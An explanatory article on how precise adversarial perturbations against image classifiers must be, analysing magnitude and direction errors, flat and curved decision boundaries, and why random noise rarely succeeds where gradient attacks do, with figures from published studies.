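# How precise an adversarial perturbation must be: tolerance to errors in size and direction

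## What it means for an adversarial perturbation to miss

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen so that the model gives a wrong answer. In the standard example, an attacker makes an image classifier name the wrong object by altering the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated the effect in deep neural networks in 2014. Researchers have since published many attacks, which are algorithms that compute such perturbations, and many defences against them.

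Much of this work concerns whether a successful perturbation exists and how small it can be, which is a separate question from how precise the perturbation must be. Its length or direction can be wrong because the attacker knows the model only roughly or because something alters the image afterwards. Measuring how much error an attack tolerates requires a reference point, and the literature uses several that are easy to confuse.

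### Images as points

A greyscale image is a list of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour image has three values per pixel. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scale each value to between 0 and 1 and treat the list as a point in a space with one axis per value. Adding a perturbation δ to the image moves this point. The number of axes is the input dimension, D, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

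The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score, which divides the space of images into regions that each have a single output. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. A perturbation must move the image across this boundary to change the output.

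Two measures of size are common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. Shifting every value by 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale) has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 at any resolution, but its ℓ2 length is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on a 224 by 224 image. A budget ε, the largest perturbation the attacker may use, therefore has to be stated with its norm. Neither norm matches human perception well, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also acknowledge that an ℓ2 limit is not very realistic for images, but they use it because its geometry is clear. Most of what follows uses ℓ2 because angles are Euclidean too.

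Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) traces this division to a 2019 taxonomy and cites a newer classification from the US standards institute NIST. The amount of information available to black-box attackers also varies. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) assumes the attacker can read the numerical loss for each input, whereas *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses only whether the model's answer changed.

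### How attacks choose a perturbation

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the true label, and the loss gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each pixel value rises. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

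δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss at the image).

The fast gradient sign method is optimal for a linear model with an ℓ∞ budget, because each input value affects the output separately and should change by the full amount allowed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the slopes change as the input changes, so the method is only an approximation.

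Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and, if the point has left the budget, projects it back inside. In Ilyas and colleagues' formulation, each step follows the normalised gradient under an ℓ2 budget and the gradient's sign under an ℓ∞ budget.

FGSM and PGD try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, while minimum-norm attacks look for the shortest perturbation that works. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the answer changes. In practice it then goes a little further to make sure of the result, for instance by applying 1.02 times the perturbation, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises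 the perturbation's size plus a constant times a penalty that reaches zero once the wanted class has the top score. An outer search looks for the smallest constant that still gives a success. This is slow (the original experiments ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 constants), but it finds much shorter perturbations than DeepFool.

### Wrong size and wrong direction

The boundary distance ρ is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the model's answer for a given image, and the optimal direction is the direction of that perturbation. The magnitude ratio r/ρ compares a perturbation's length r with this minimum. The direction error θ is the angle between the perturbation and the optimal direction. Papers often report its cosine, which is 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for a right angle. The tolerance of an attack is the range of ratios and angles over which it still succeeds.

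An image with only two pixel values is enough to show both errors. Suppose there are two classes, and that after changes a and b to the two values the correct class leads its rival by

0.5 − a − 7b.

The boundary is the straight line where this lead is zero. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the shortest perturbation in such a linear case as the negative gradient of the lead, multiplied by the lead and divided by the gradient's squared length. Here that gives a = 0.01 and b = 0.07, so ρ is about 0.071.

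| a | b | Length | Magnitude ratio | Direction error | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.071 | 1.00 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.80 | 0° | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 1.00 | 37° | 0.1 |
| 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.088 | 1.25 | 37° | 0 |

A perturbation leaves a lead of 0.1 if it points in the right direction but is 20% too short, or if it has the right length but points 37 degrees away. Making the misdirected one 25% longer brings it to the boundary, so extra length can compensate for an error in direction. When the boundary is flat, the extra length needed depends on the cosine of the angle.

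FGSM also produces the misdirected perturbation here, which changes both values equally. This direction is better by ℓ∞ size, because it reaches the boundary with a largest change of 0.0625, whereas the shortest ℓ2 path needs 0.07. An attack can therefore be optimal under its own norm and still have a direction error of 37 degrees relative to the shortest ℓ2 path.

### Three directions that are not the same

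In the example, the gradient at the image points along the shortest path to the boundary because the lead is linear. Multiplying the lead by (1 − 6a + 2b) leaves the nearest boundary and the shortest path unchanged, because this factor stays positive around the image. But the lead at the image now falls fastest along (4, 6), which is 26 degrees from the shortest path, and FGSM's equal changes point a further 11 degrees from the shortest path. The loss gradient, the shortest path and the attack's output now have three different directions, so "20 degrees off" describes a different set of perturbations depending on which direction the angle is measured from.

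The shortest perturbation must meet the decision boundary at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient there. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used this to check DeepFool on three CIFAR-10 networks, measuring the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at the point where it ended. The cosine was 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WideResNet-28-10, which are deeper. Those two values correspond to angles of roughly 80 degrees. The researchers then added a step to DeepFool that straightens the perturbation, which raised the cosines for the two deeper networks to 0.72 and 0.80.

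DeepFool's perturbations are also too long. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, their median length was 0.31, against 0.09 for the modified version. Taking DeepFool's output as the distance to the boundary would therefore overestimate that distance more than threefold. The 0.09 is itself only the best result from one attack, so the true distance may be smaller. Experimental values of ρ for large networks are generally upper bounds of this kind.

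*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), an unpolished preprint, compares the gradient of the score difference at the image with the same gradient at the boundary point DeepFool returned. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the two was 0.34 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.85 for a network trained on PGD examples. DeepFool often doesn't find the nearest boundary point on a ResNet-18, so the 0.34 is an unreliable estimate of the cosine between the gradient at the image and the shortest path to the boundary. Gomes also has doubts about the reliance on DeepFool.

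The same preprint compared the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produced at a budget of 8/255. On the ordinary ResNet-18, the average cosine between them was 0.06, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees. PGD reduced the network's accuracy from 97.5% to zero, and FGSM reduced it to 43%. A perturbation can therefore succeed at 86 degrees from PGD's, so that angle does not measure an error in direction. FGSM probably succeeds partly because its perturbation is so large. If this network's boundary is about as close as the 0.09 that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found for a WideResNet on the same images, a full 8/255 step is nearly twenty times the boundary distance.

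Researchers disagree about how far the gradient turns between an image and the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being close to linear, which would keep the gradient nearly constant. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its FGSM version, found that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, and took this as a refutation. Yet Carlini and Wagner had found that the target class's score changes almost linearly along the line to their own adversarial examples, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because many small bends can add up to a nearly straight line. Even if the score were exactly linear along that line, its slope there is only one component of the gradient, and the other D − 1 components can change enough to turn the gradient a long way.

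Some studies measure how far a perturbation can stray from a finished attack and still succeed. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) takes an attack's direction, mixes in random noise while keeping the length fixed, and counts how often the model still errs. Angles are then measured from the attack's output, which may lie far enough inside the wrong region that small errors in any direction leave it there. The shortest perturbation has no such margin, so at a magnitude ratio of exactly 1, any direction error makes it fail. A tolerance measured around a PGD perturbation therefore doesn't apply to the optimal direction, or vice versa.

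### Where the error enters

Some error arises while the attacker is computing the perturbation. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient, for instance by moving the input a small distance in some direction and dividing the change in the loss by that distance. Ilyas and colleagues judge such an estimate by its inner product with the true loss gradient at the current point. *HopSkipJumpAttack* estimates a gradient at a point on the decision boundary and bounds the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient there, so even estimation error is measured in different ways.

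An attacker can also use the gradient of a substitute model, but it can be very poorly aligned with the attacked model's gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports average cosines of 0.016 and 0.0021 between the two gradients. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in absolute value, though positive and negative values cancel on average.

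None of these figures is the direction error of the perturbation that comes out at the end. An iterative attack estimates a new gradient at every step, and later steps can make up for earlier ones. A cosine of 0.1 at each step doesn't imply a cosine of 0.1 for the final result, and with FGSM even a perfect gradient gives an imperfect ℓ2 direction. (If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the angle between the gradient and its own sign vector is about 37 degrees in any high dimension, the same as in the two-pixel example.)

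Error can also enter after the perturbation is finished, through noise, printing or compression, and no later step corrects it. The mildest case is the rounding that happens when an image is saved, because attacks compute with continuous numbers but image files store whole brightness levels. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of only 0.32. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of each image in that experiment, this is about a sixth of a brightness level per value, and rounding would erase it completely. Carlini and Wagner report that in practice rounding degraded their examples slightly, and that when it mattered they could repair the damage by adjusting one pixel value at a time. An attacker who controls the final file can make this repair. An attacker whose perturbation has to pass through someone else's camera cannot, so the perturbation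 must be able to tolerate the error from the start.

### Any wrong class, or one chosen class

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, so the perturbation must reach that class's region, which is usually further away. Carlini and Wagner attacked the network Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, and their perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.32 for any wrong class, 0.96 for a class picked at random and 2.22 for the least likely class. If we treat these lengths as boundary distances, a perturbation of length 1 has a magnitude ratio of about 3 for an untargeted attack, just over 1 for a random target and under a half for the least likely class.

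Direction also matters more for a targeted attack. In the same experiments, FGSM changed the answer on every image, at an average ℓ∞ size of 0.004. When it had to reach a randomly chosen class, it succeeded on 2% of images, and for the least likely class it succeeded on none. The step size was varied to find one that worked, so the attack failed because the single direction FGSM picked did not lead into the target's region. A version with many small steps reached the random class on 99% of images and the least likely class on 98%.

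A targeted attack can also fail by overshooting, because a perturbation that is too large may push the input past the chosen class and into a third one. An untargeted attack would still succeed in that case.

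## How size makes up for a wrong direction

In the two-pixel example, a perturbation pointing 37 degrees away from the shortest path still reached the boundary when it was 25% longer than that path. The same relation between angle and length holds for any flat boundary, with any number of pixels.

### The flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the class by whether the total is positive or negative. A perturbation changes this total by its own weighted sum. The perturbation succeeds if this change has the opposite sign to the total and is larger in magnitude (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*).

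Let S be the size of the total at the image and W the Euclidean length of the list of weights. The total shrinks fastest along the optimal direction, where each unit of length removes W from it. The boundary distance is therefore ρ = S/W. A perturbation of length r at an angle θ to the optimal direction removes only W · r cos θ. It reaches the boundary when W · r cos θ is at least S, and dividing both sides by W gives

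r cos θ ≥ ρ.

The largest direction error that a perturbation of length r can tolerate is therefore arccos(ρ/r).

| Magnitude ratio r/ρ | Smallest cosine that succeeds | Largest direction error | Movement parallel to the boundary at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 25° | 0.46ρ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60° | 1.7ρ |
| 5 | 0.2 | 78° | 4.9ρ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 84° | 9.9ρ |

The first small increase in length adds the most tolerance to errors in angle. A perturbation 1% longer than the distance to the boundary can be off by 8 degrees, while doubling the length from 5 to 10 times that distance adds only 6 degrees. At 90 degrees no length is enough, because the perturbation runs parallel to the boundary. The cosine of the angle is easier to reason with than the angle itself, since a perturbation k times as long as the boundary distance needs a cosine of at least 1/k.

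The last column shows how much of a badly aimed perturbation is wasted. At a ratio of 10 and an angle of 84 degrees, the perturbation moves the input ρ towards the boundary and almost 10ρ sideways. The formula is reliable only if the boundary stays flat over that whole distance, so it may be unreliable for deep networks, whose boundaries curve.

A restriction on the attacker can also cause a direction error. Vilucchio and colleagues study attacks that fool the classifier but leave the true class unchanged. In their model, the true class also depends on a weighted total, but with somewhat different weights from the classifier's. An attacker who must keep the true total constant can only move at right angles to the true weights. If the cosine between the two sets of weights is m, the best direction still allowed has a cosine of √(1 − m²) with the unrestricted optimum. For m = 0.9, the direction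 is off by at least 64 degrees, so the perturbation must be at least 2.3 times as long as the distance to the boundary.

### When the limit is on each pixel

Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the best attack on a linear classifier is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by ε. If the signs of all the changes are right, the classifier's weighted sum moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attack works if this is at least S. The same calculation applies to a deep network, with the gradient's entries in place of the weights, as long as they stay roughly constant over the perturbation.

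Suppose the attacker knows the right sign for a fraction q of the pixel values and guesses the rest by coin toss. Each guess is as likely to hurt as to help, so the guessed signs contribute nothing on average. The known signs contribute q times the full gain on average, so the budget has to grow by a factor of about 1/q to reach the full gain. An attacker who knows a tenth of the signs needs about ten times the budget.

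The attacker knows a fraction q of the signs and guesses the rest by coin toss, so more than q of them turn out right. With q = 0.1, the coin tosses get another 45% of the signs right, for a total of 55%. If p is the total fraction of correct signs, the gain is 2p − 1 times the maximum. An attack with 55% of its signs right has 10% of the full effect, and one with 50% right has no effect.

The total effect of the guessed signs also stays close to its average when there are many pixels. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the guesses typically add or remove about 1.25/√D of the full gain. This is 0.3% for a 224 by 224 colour image and about 2% for CIFAR-10, so for q = 0.1 the rule is accurate to within a few per cent on the larger images.

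It is less accurate if the known signs are not a representative sample. With the same bell curve, the steepest tenth of the entries accounts for 26% of the total slope, so an attacker who knows those signs and guesses the others needs only 3.9 times the budget. Knowing the signs of the flattest tenth gives almost no help.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, changing a pixel whose sign is a guess does not reduce the change allowed at other pixels. Under an ℓ2 limit it does, so an attacker who changes only the pixels with known signs gets the same expected gain from a shorter perturbation. If a fraction q of the signs is known, the required ℓ2 length then grows by a factor of 1/√q instead of 1/q. With 1% of the signs, the perturbation must be 10 times as long instead of 100 times.

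### How well a random direction does

An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still pick a direction at random. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the optimal direction, the cosine of the angle between the random and optimal directions is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's D coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/D and a typical cosine is about 1/√D in size. As D grows, the distribution of √D times the cosine approaches a standard normal distribution, a classical theorem that *Spherical Discrepancy Minimization and Algorithmic Lower Bounds for Covering the Sphere* (2019) relies on.

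For CIFAR-10, 1/√D is 0.018, which corresponds to an angle about one degree short of a right angle. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the angle is only 0.15 degrees short. By the condition r cos θ ≥ ρ, a random perturbation has to be about √D times as long as the distance to the boundary, which is 55 times on CIFAR-10 and 388 times on the larger image. At that length, one random direction in six succeeds. Half of all directions point away from the boundary and fail at any length.

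Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this √D gap for linear classifiers. They wanted to explain why deep networks that tolerate a lot of random noise fail under tiny adversarial changes, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to other norms and to boundaries that are only approximately flat. For noise with an ℓ∞ limit, the gap is roughly the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length, which is about 0.8√D for randomly chosen weights. A classifier that uses only one pixel has no such gap, because random noise has a fair chance of having the right sign at that pixel.

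Noise can also be uneven, with more variance in some directions than in others. In Franceschi and colleagues' result for Gaussian noise, the length the noise needs depends on how much of its variance lies along the classifier's weights. Evenly spread noise has 1/D of its variance in that direction. Noise with 1% of its variance there needs a length of only around 10ρ, whatever the number of pixels.

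An attacker limited to certain directions also needs a larger perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can only use a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace, but who finds the best direction within it. The cosine between that direction and the optimal one is about √(m/D), so the attacker needs about √(D/m) times the boundary distance. This factor is 10 when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, and √D when m = 1, the same as for a random direction.

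### A wide cone that holds almost nothing

Random perturbations ten times the boundary distance almost never succeed on real images, even though the table above shows that any direction within 84 degrees works at a ratio of 10. This is because few directions fall within that angle when D is large.

Take a ball of radius 1 and keep only the points whose direction has a cosine of at least c with the optimal direction. They form a cone with a rounded end, and its share of the ball's volume is the share of directions it contains. If c is at most about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − c²), centred at distance c along the axis. A ball's volume grows with the D-th power of its radius, so

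share of directions ≤ (1 − c²)^(D/2) ≤ exp(−Dc²/2).

For c = 0.17, the cone extends 80 degrees from its axis. In three dimensions, it would contain about 41% of all directions. On CIFAR-10, the bound on this fraction is below 10^-19. With D = 150,528, the exponent Dc²/2 is about 2,175, so the cone contains less than 10^-900 of all directions.

A set of directions can therefore span a wide angle and still be a negligible fraction of all directions. A perturbation six times as long as the distance to a flat boundary can cross it even when pointing 80 degrees away from the shortest path, but drawing directions at random will practically never find such a perturbation.

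However, an attacker needs little information to get inside the cone. By the subspace result, a random subspace with about 4,350 dimensions, under 3% of the total, typically contains a direction with a cosine of 0.17 with the right direction. An attacker who can search that subspace systematically can reach a region that blind guessing would never hit. An attack can therefore tolerate a large error in direction, provided it is still at least weakly correlated with the right direction.

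### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its component along any fixed direction follows the same bell curve, also with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. Only the component along the optimal direction matters for a flat boundary, and the answer changes when that component exceeds ρ. This happens with probability

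Φ(−ρ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. The error rate stays under 50% at any noise level, since half the noise pushes the image away from the boundary.

The dimension D matters because the length of the noise is close to σ√D. The table gives error rates for noise of different lengths, expressed as multiples of the distance to the boundary.

| Noise length divided by ρ | CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) | 224 by 224 colour image (D = 150,528) |
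|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 × 10^-8 | below 10^-300 |
| 25 | 1.3% | about 10^-54 |
| 50 | 13% | 4 × 10^-15 |
| 100 | 29% | 0.005% |
| 400 | 44% | 17% |

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear model's error rate under noise and use the formula to calculate the distance to its boundary. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, that noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the boundary. In their view, a model that makes even occasional mistakes in noise should be expected to have small adversarial perturbations, even if the shape of its boundary is not unusual.

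They tested this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD found. For most images, the two were related almost as they would be in a linear model. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated the most, and its boundaries were farther away than a linear model would predict from its errors in noise.

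One of their examples also shows a limit of the method, which is that the rate of errors towards one class can't be used to tell how close the other classes are. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From this rate, the formula predicts a boundary with the poodle class at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one reasonably close to that, at 0.189. But an untargeted attack on the same photograph reached a third class, the indri, at only 0.024.

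### Why noise fails where attacks succeed

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, ask how a network can withstand heavy noise and yet fail under a tiny attack. Their starting point is a flat boundary at distance ρ and random perturbations drawn evenly from a ball of radius r. They prove that at most

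½ (1 − ρ²/r²)^(D/2)

of these perturbations change the answer. This is half the bound for the cone with cosine ρ/r, and it also shrinks exponentially as D grows. They then extend the argument to random images and to boundaries that bend to a limited degree.

For each image, they tried 256 lengths along the direction of the loss gradient to find the shortest that changed the network's answer. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to a multiple of that length, and counted the image as vulnerable if any of them changed the answer. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and used two existing networks, ResNet-50 and VGG19, for ImageNet.

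| | CIFAR-10 test images | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack succeeds | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Any of 2,000 random perturbations succeeds, at 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | almost none | almost none |
| The same, at 5 times | 2.6% | almost none | almost none |
| The same, at 10 times | 41% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

(The CIFAR-10 figures are medians over nine class pairs, and the rows for random perturbations count only images on which the gradient attack succeeded.)

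As the theory predicts, images with more pixels resist noise better, but the measured success rates don't match the predicted ones. On CIFAR-10, if the boundary were flat and the attack's length away from each image, at least one of 2,000 random perturbations ten times that long would succeed on about 3 images in 100,000. The measured rate was 41%.

Much of the difference probably comes from how Sutton and colleagues measured the distance. They used the length of an attack along a single gradient direction, which is only an upper bound on ρ. If the true distance were about 60% of that length, the flat formula would give roughly the observed 41%. The gap on ImageNet is harder to explain this way, because the true distance would have to be about a twelfth of the attack's length, at least for the few images that noise affected.

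We can do the same check on two individual CIFAR-10 images. For a picture of a cat, the attack had a length of 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 perturbations ten times as long changed the answer. A flat boundary would produce that rate if it were 0.61 away. For an aeroplane, the attack had a length of 0.39, and 4 of 2,000 perturbations ten times as long succeeded, which corresponds to a distance of 0.20. Both distances are shorter than the attacks. The attacks may have taken an indirect route to the boundary, the boundary may bend towards the noise, or both, and we cannot tell which from these estimates.

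Ford and colleagues treat errors on noisy inputs as a sign that adversarial examples are near, while Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is a hopeless way to find them. The two papers hold different things constant. With a fixed σ per pixel, the noise gets longer as pixels are added, and the error rate Φ(−ρ/σ) does not depend on D. With a fixed total length, the noise per pixel shrinks and the errors vanish. Sutton and colleagues note this difference when they warn about noise with a fixed ℓ∞ size. In both cases, noise is harmless when its length is well below √D times the boundary distance.

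For the same reason, noise is no longer harmless if the distance to the boundary shrinks as D grows. Sutton and colleagues construct such a case from two classes that fill the two halves of a ball and touch along the flat face. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional half-ball lies within a distance of order 1/√D of that face. A random perturbation of fixed length also moves a point about 1/√D towards or away from the face, so it changes a constant share of the answers in any dimension. If a fixed gap separates the classes, this share falls to zero as D grows. A small margin around the data is therefore enough to hide a classifier's weakness from random testing, even though an attacker with the gradient can cross it easily.

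In their model with a flat boundary, extra length also lets a perturbation made for one image work on others. They prove that, in high enough dimensions, a perturbation that carries one image past the boundary by some fixed margin will also move almost every other image of the same class across it. The images in the model all share the same optimal direction and lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary, so the margin only has to cover the small differences in distance.

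## When the boundary is curved

Moving sideways doesn't change the distance to a flat boundary, so making a perturbation longer can always compensate for a direction error of less than 90 degrees. If the boundary is curved, moving sideways also changes the remaining distance. A badly aimed perturbation crosses sooner than it would cross a flat boundary if the boundary bends towards the image, and may never cross if the boundary bends away.

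### A spherical boundary

Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius R, and its nearest point is at distance ρ from the image. If the image sits inside the sphere and the wrong class outside, the boundary bends towards the image. If the wrong class fills the sphere and the image sits outside, it bends away. The image is R − ρ from the centre in the first case and R + ρ in the second. By the law of cosines, a perturbation of length r and direction error θ ends in the wrong class if

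- image inside: cos θ ≥ (2Rρ − ρ² − r²) / (2r(R − ρ))
- image outside: cos θ ≥ (2Rρ + ρ² + r²) / (2r(R + ρ))

As R grows, both conditions approach the rule for a flat boundary, cos θ ≥ ρ/r. The table gives the largest direction error at which the perturbation still succeeds when R is ten times ρ.

| Magnitude ratio r/ρ | Boundary bends away | Flat boundary | Boundary bends towards the image |
|---|---|---|---|
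| 1.1 | 23° | 25° | 26° |
| 2 | 55° | 60° | 65° |
| 5 | 65° | 78° | 94° |
| 10 | 57° | 84° | 117° |
| 20 | 17° | 87° | any direction |

Curvature hardly matters for short perturbations, because moving sideways by s changes the distance to the boundary by only about s²/(2R), where R is the sphere's radius. It matters a great deal by the time the perturbation is 5 times as long as the original distance to the boundary. If the input is inside the sphere, a perturbation of that length can succeed even when it points slightly away from the nearest boundary point. If the input is outside, a perturbation of any length fails if it points more than 65 degrees away from the nearest boundary point. The tolerance also shrinks once the perturbation is more than about 4.6 times the original distance, because longer perturbations pass through the wrong class's region and out the other side.

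The effect is even larger for random noise, which is nearly always close to 90 degrees from the optimal direction. Inside the sphere, a perturbation at exactly 90 degrees reaches the boundary at a length of √(2Rρ − ρ²), which is 4.4ρ here. At 5ρ, practically every random direction would succeed on a CIFAR-10 image, whereas with a flat boundary only one in six succeeds even at 55ρ.

Sutton and colleagues found that random perturbations ten times as long as a successful attack almost never changed a network's answer on ImageNet. Nearly all of them would have succeeded if the boundary had curved towards the image equally in all directions with a radius under about 50ρ. But a boundary can still curve sharply in a few directions. If it curves in 50 of 3,072 directions, noise has only 1.6% of its squared length in those 50, so the curvature barely affects it. The effect of noise depends on the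 average curvature, while an attacker can look for the directions where the curvature helps most.

### How flat is flat enough

*Robustness of classifiers* proves that the √(D/m) rule for an attacker confined to a random m-dimensional subspace still roughly holds for curved boundaries, provided they don't curve too much. It measures curvature using the largest ball on each side of the boundary that touches a given boundary point and stays inside one class's region. R is the smallest radius of these balls, taken over both sides and all boundary points.

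The spherical example shows why R has to be large. If the boundary bends away, a perturbation in the subspace's best direction, whose cosine is about √(m/D), reaches it only if R is at least about 2(D/m)ρ. The theorem requires a somewhat larger radius, R ≥ 5ζ(D/m)ρ, where ζ depends on m and the desired confidence, and is close to 1 for large subspaces. Under this condition, the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace is within a constant factor of √(D/m)ρ.

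For a ten-class CIFAR-10 network and a random 250-dimensional subspace, the theorem's constants imply, at 95% confidence, that if R is at least 91ρ, the attacker needs a perturbation 2.6 to 6.2 times the boundary distance. The flat approximation gives 3.5 times. The curvature condition applies separately to the boundary between the image's class and each other class close enough to matter, so the sharp corners where two such boundaries meet don't violate it.

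The theorem is much less informative about pure noise, the case m = 1. A few random directions run almost parallel to the boundary, and covering them at the same confidence requires a radius nearly 40 billion times the distance to the boundary. I doubt that any trained network meets this condition, so the noise resistance of real networks has to be measured.

The experiments covered four networks: LeNet on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers drew a random subspace, searched it for the shortest successful perturbation, and divided that perturbation's length by √(D/m)ρ. The ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 for all four networks, even when the subspace had only 1% of the dimensions. At that size, its standard deviation was 0.34 on the digits, where 1% is about eight dimensions, but 0.06 to 0.08 on ImageNet.

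This is good evidence for the scaling rule, although the search may have overestimated ρ. The search resembled DeepFool, which can return perturbations much longer than the shortest. If it overestimated ρ more than it overestimated the subspace distances, the true ratios are above 1.10.

The experiments are weaker evidence about curvature itself. The researchers drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead of measuring R, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. In these slices, the boundary looked nearly flat except at the corners. But each slice contained the shortest perturbation and a random direction, and a random direction would almost certainly miss the sharply curved directions if there were only a few.

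The paper also tests a subspace that isn't random, made up of combinations of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". This subspace has 1/228 as many dimensions as the image. The shortest successful perturbation in it was still invisible, so an attacker can still succeed under quite arbitrary restrictions on direction.

### A few curved directions, shared between images

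In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for the directions that random slices miss. For two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, they found the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images and computed the principal curvatures there. These describe how sharply the boundary bends along a set of perpendicular directions. Most were close to zero, so the boundary was nearly flat in the large majority of directions, but it curved clearly in a few.

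The curved directions were also similar from image to image. The researchers collected the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted the ones the images had in common. On LeNet, the boundary near 1,000 unseen images was much more curved along these shared directions than along random ones.

They then measured what fraction of a perturbation's length lay in the space spanned by the first 200 shared directions. For random noise it was 0.25, as expected for 200 dimensions out of 3,072. For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN. LeNet also made more errors when noise was confined to the shared directions than when it was kept out of them.

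This matters for an attacker who doesn't know the right direction for a particular image. A cosine of 0.64 corresponds to an error of 50 degrees, so by the flat rule the best perturbation within the shared directions is about 1.6 times as long as the shortest one. In a random 200-dimensional subspace, it would be 3.9 times as long. The attacker still has to find the right combination of the 200 directions, but can learn the directions themselves from other images. (The flat rule is only a rough guide here, since these are the directions in which the boundary curves.)

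The result doesn't show that curvature causes the vulnerability, because a network could be sensitive to certain patterns and have a curved boundary along them for the same reason. However, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) presents a statistical model in which the least smooth direction alone determines how fast the worst-case risk grows with the size of the attack.

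### A cone is not a subspace

The "dimension" of adversarial perturbations can mean two different things. One is the number of mutually perpendicular directions in which a perturbation can succeed. With a flat boundary and a magnitude ratio of 10, the successful directions form a cone that extends 84 degrees from the optimal direction. Up to 100 perpendicular directions fit inside this cone, because each must have a cosine of at least 0.1 with the optimal direction and their squared cosines add up to at most 1. In general, a perturbation k times as long as the boundary distance can succeed in up to k² perpendicular directions.

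These 100 directions span a 100-dimensional subspace, but most attacks in that subspace fail. The reverse of any of the 100 directions points away from the boundary. Subtracting one direction from another gives a direction parallel to the boundary, so a perturbation along it fails at any length.

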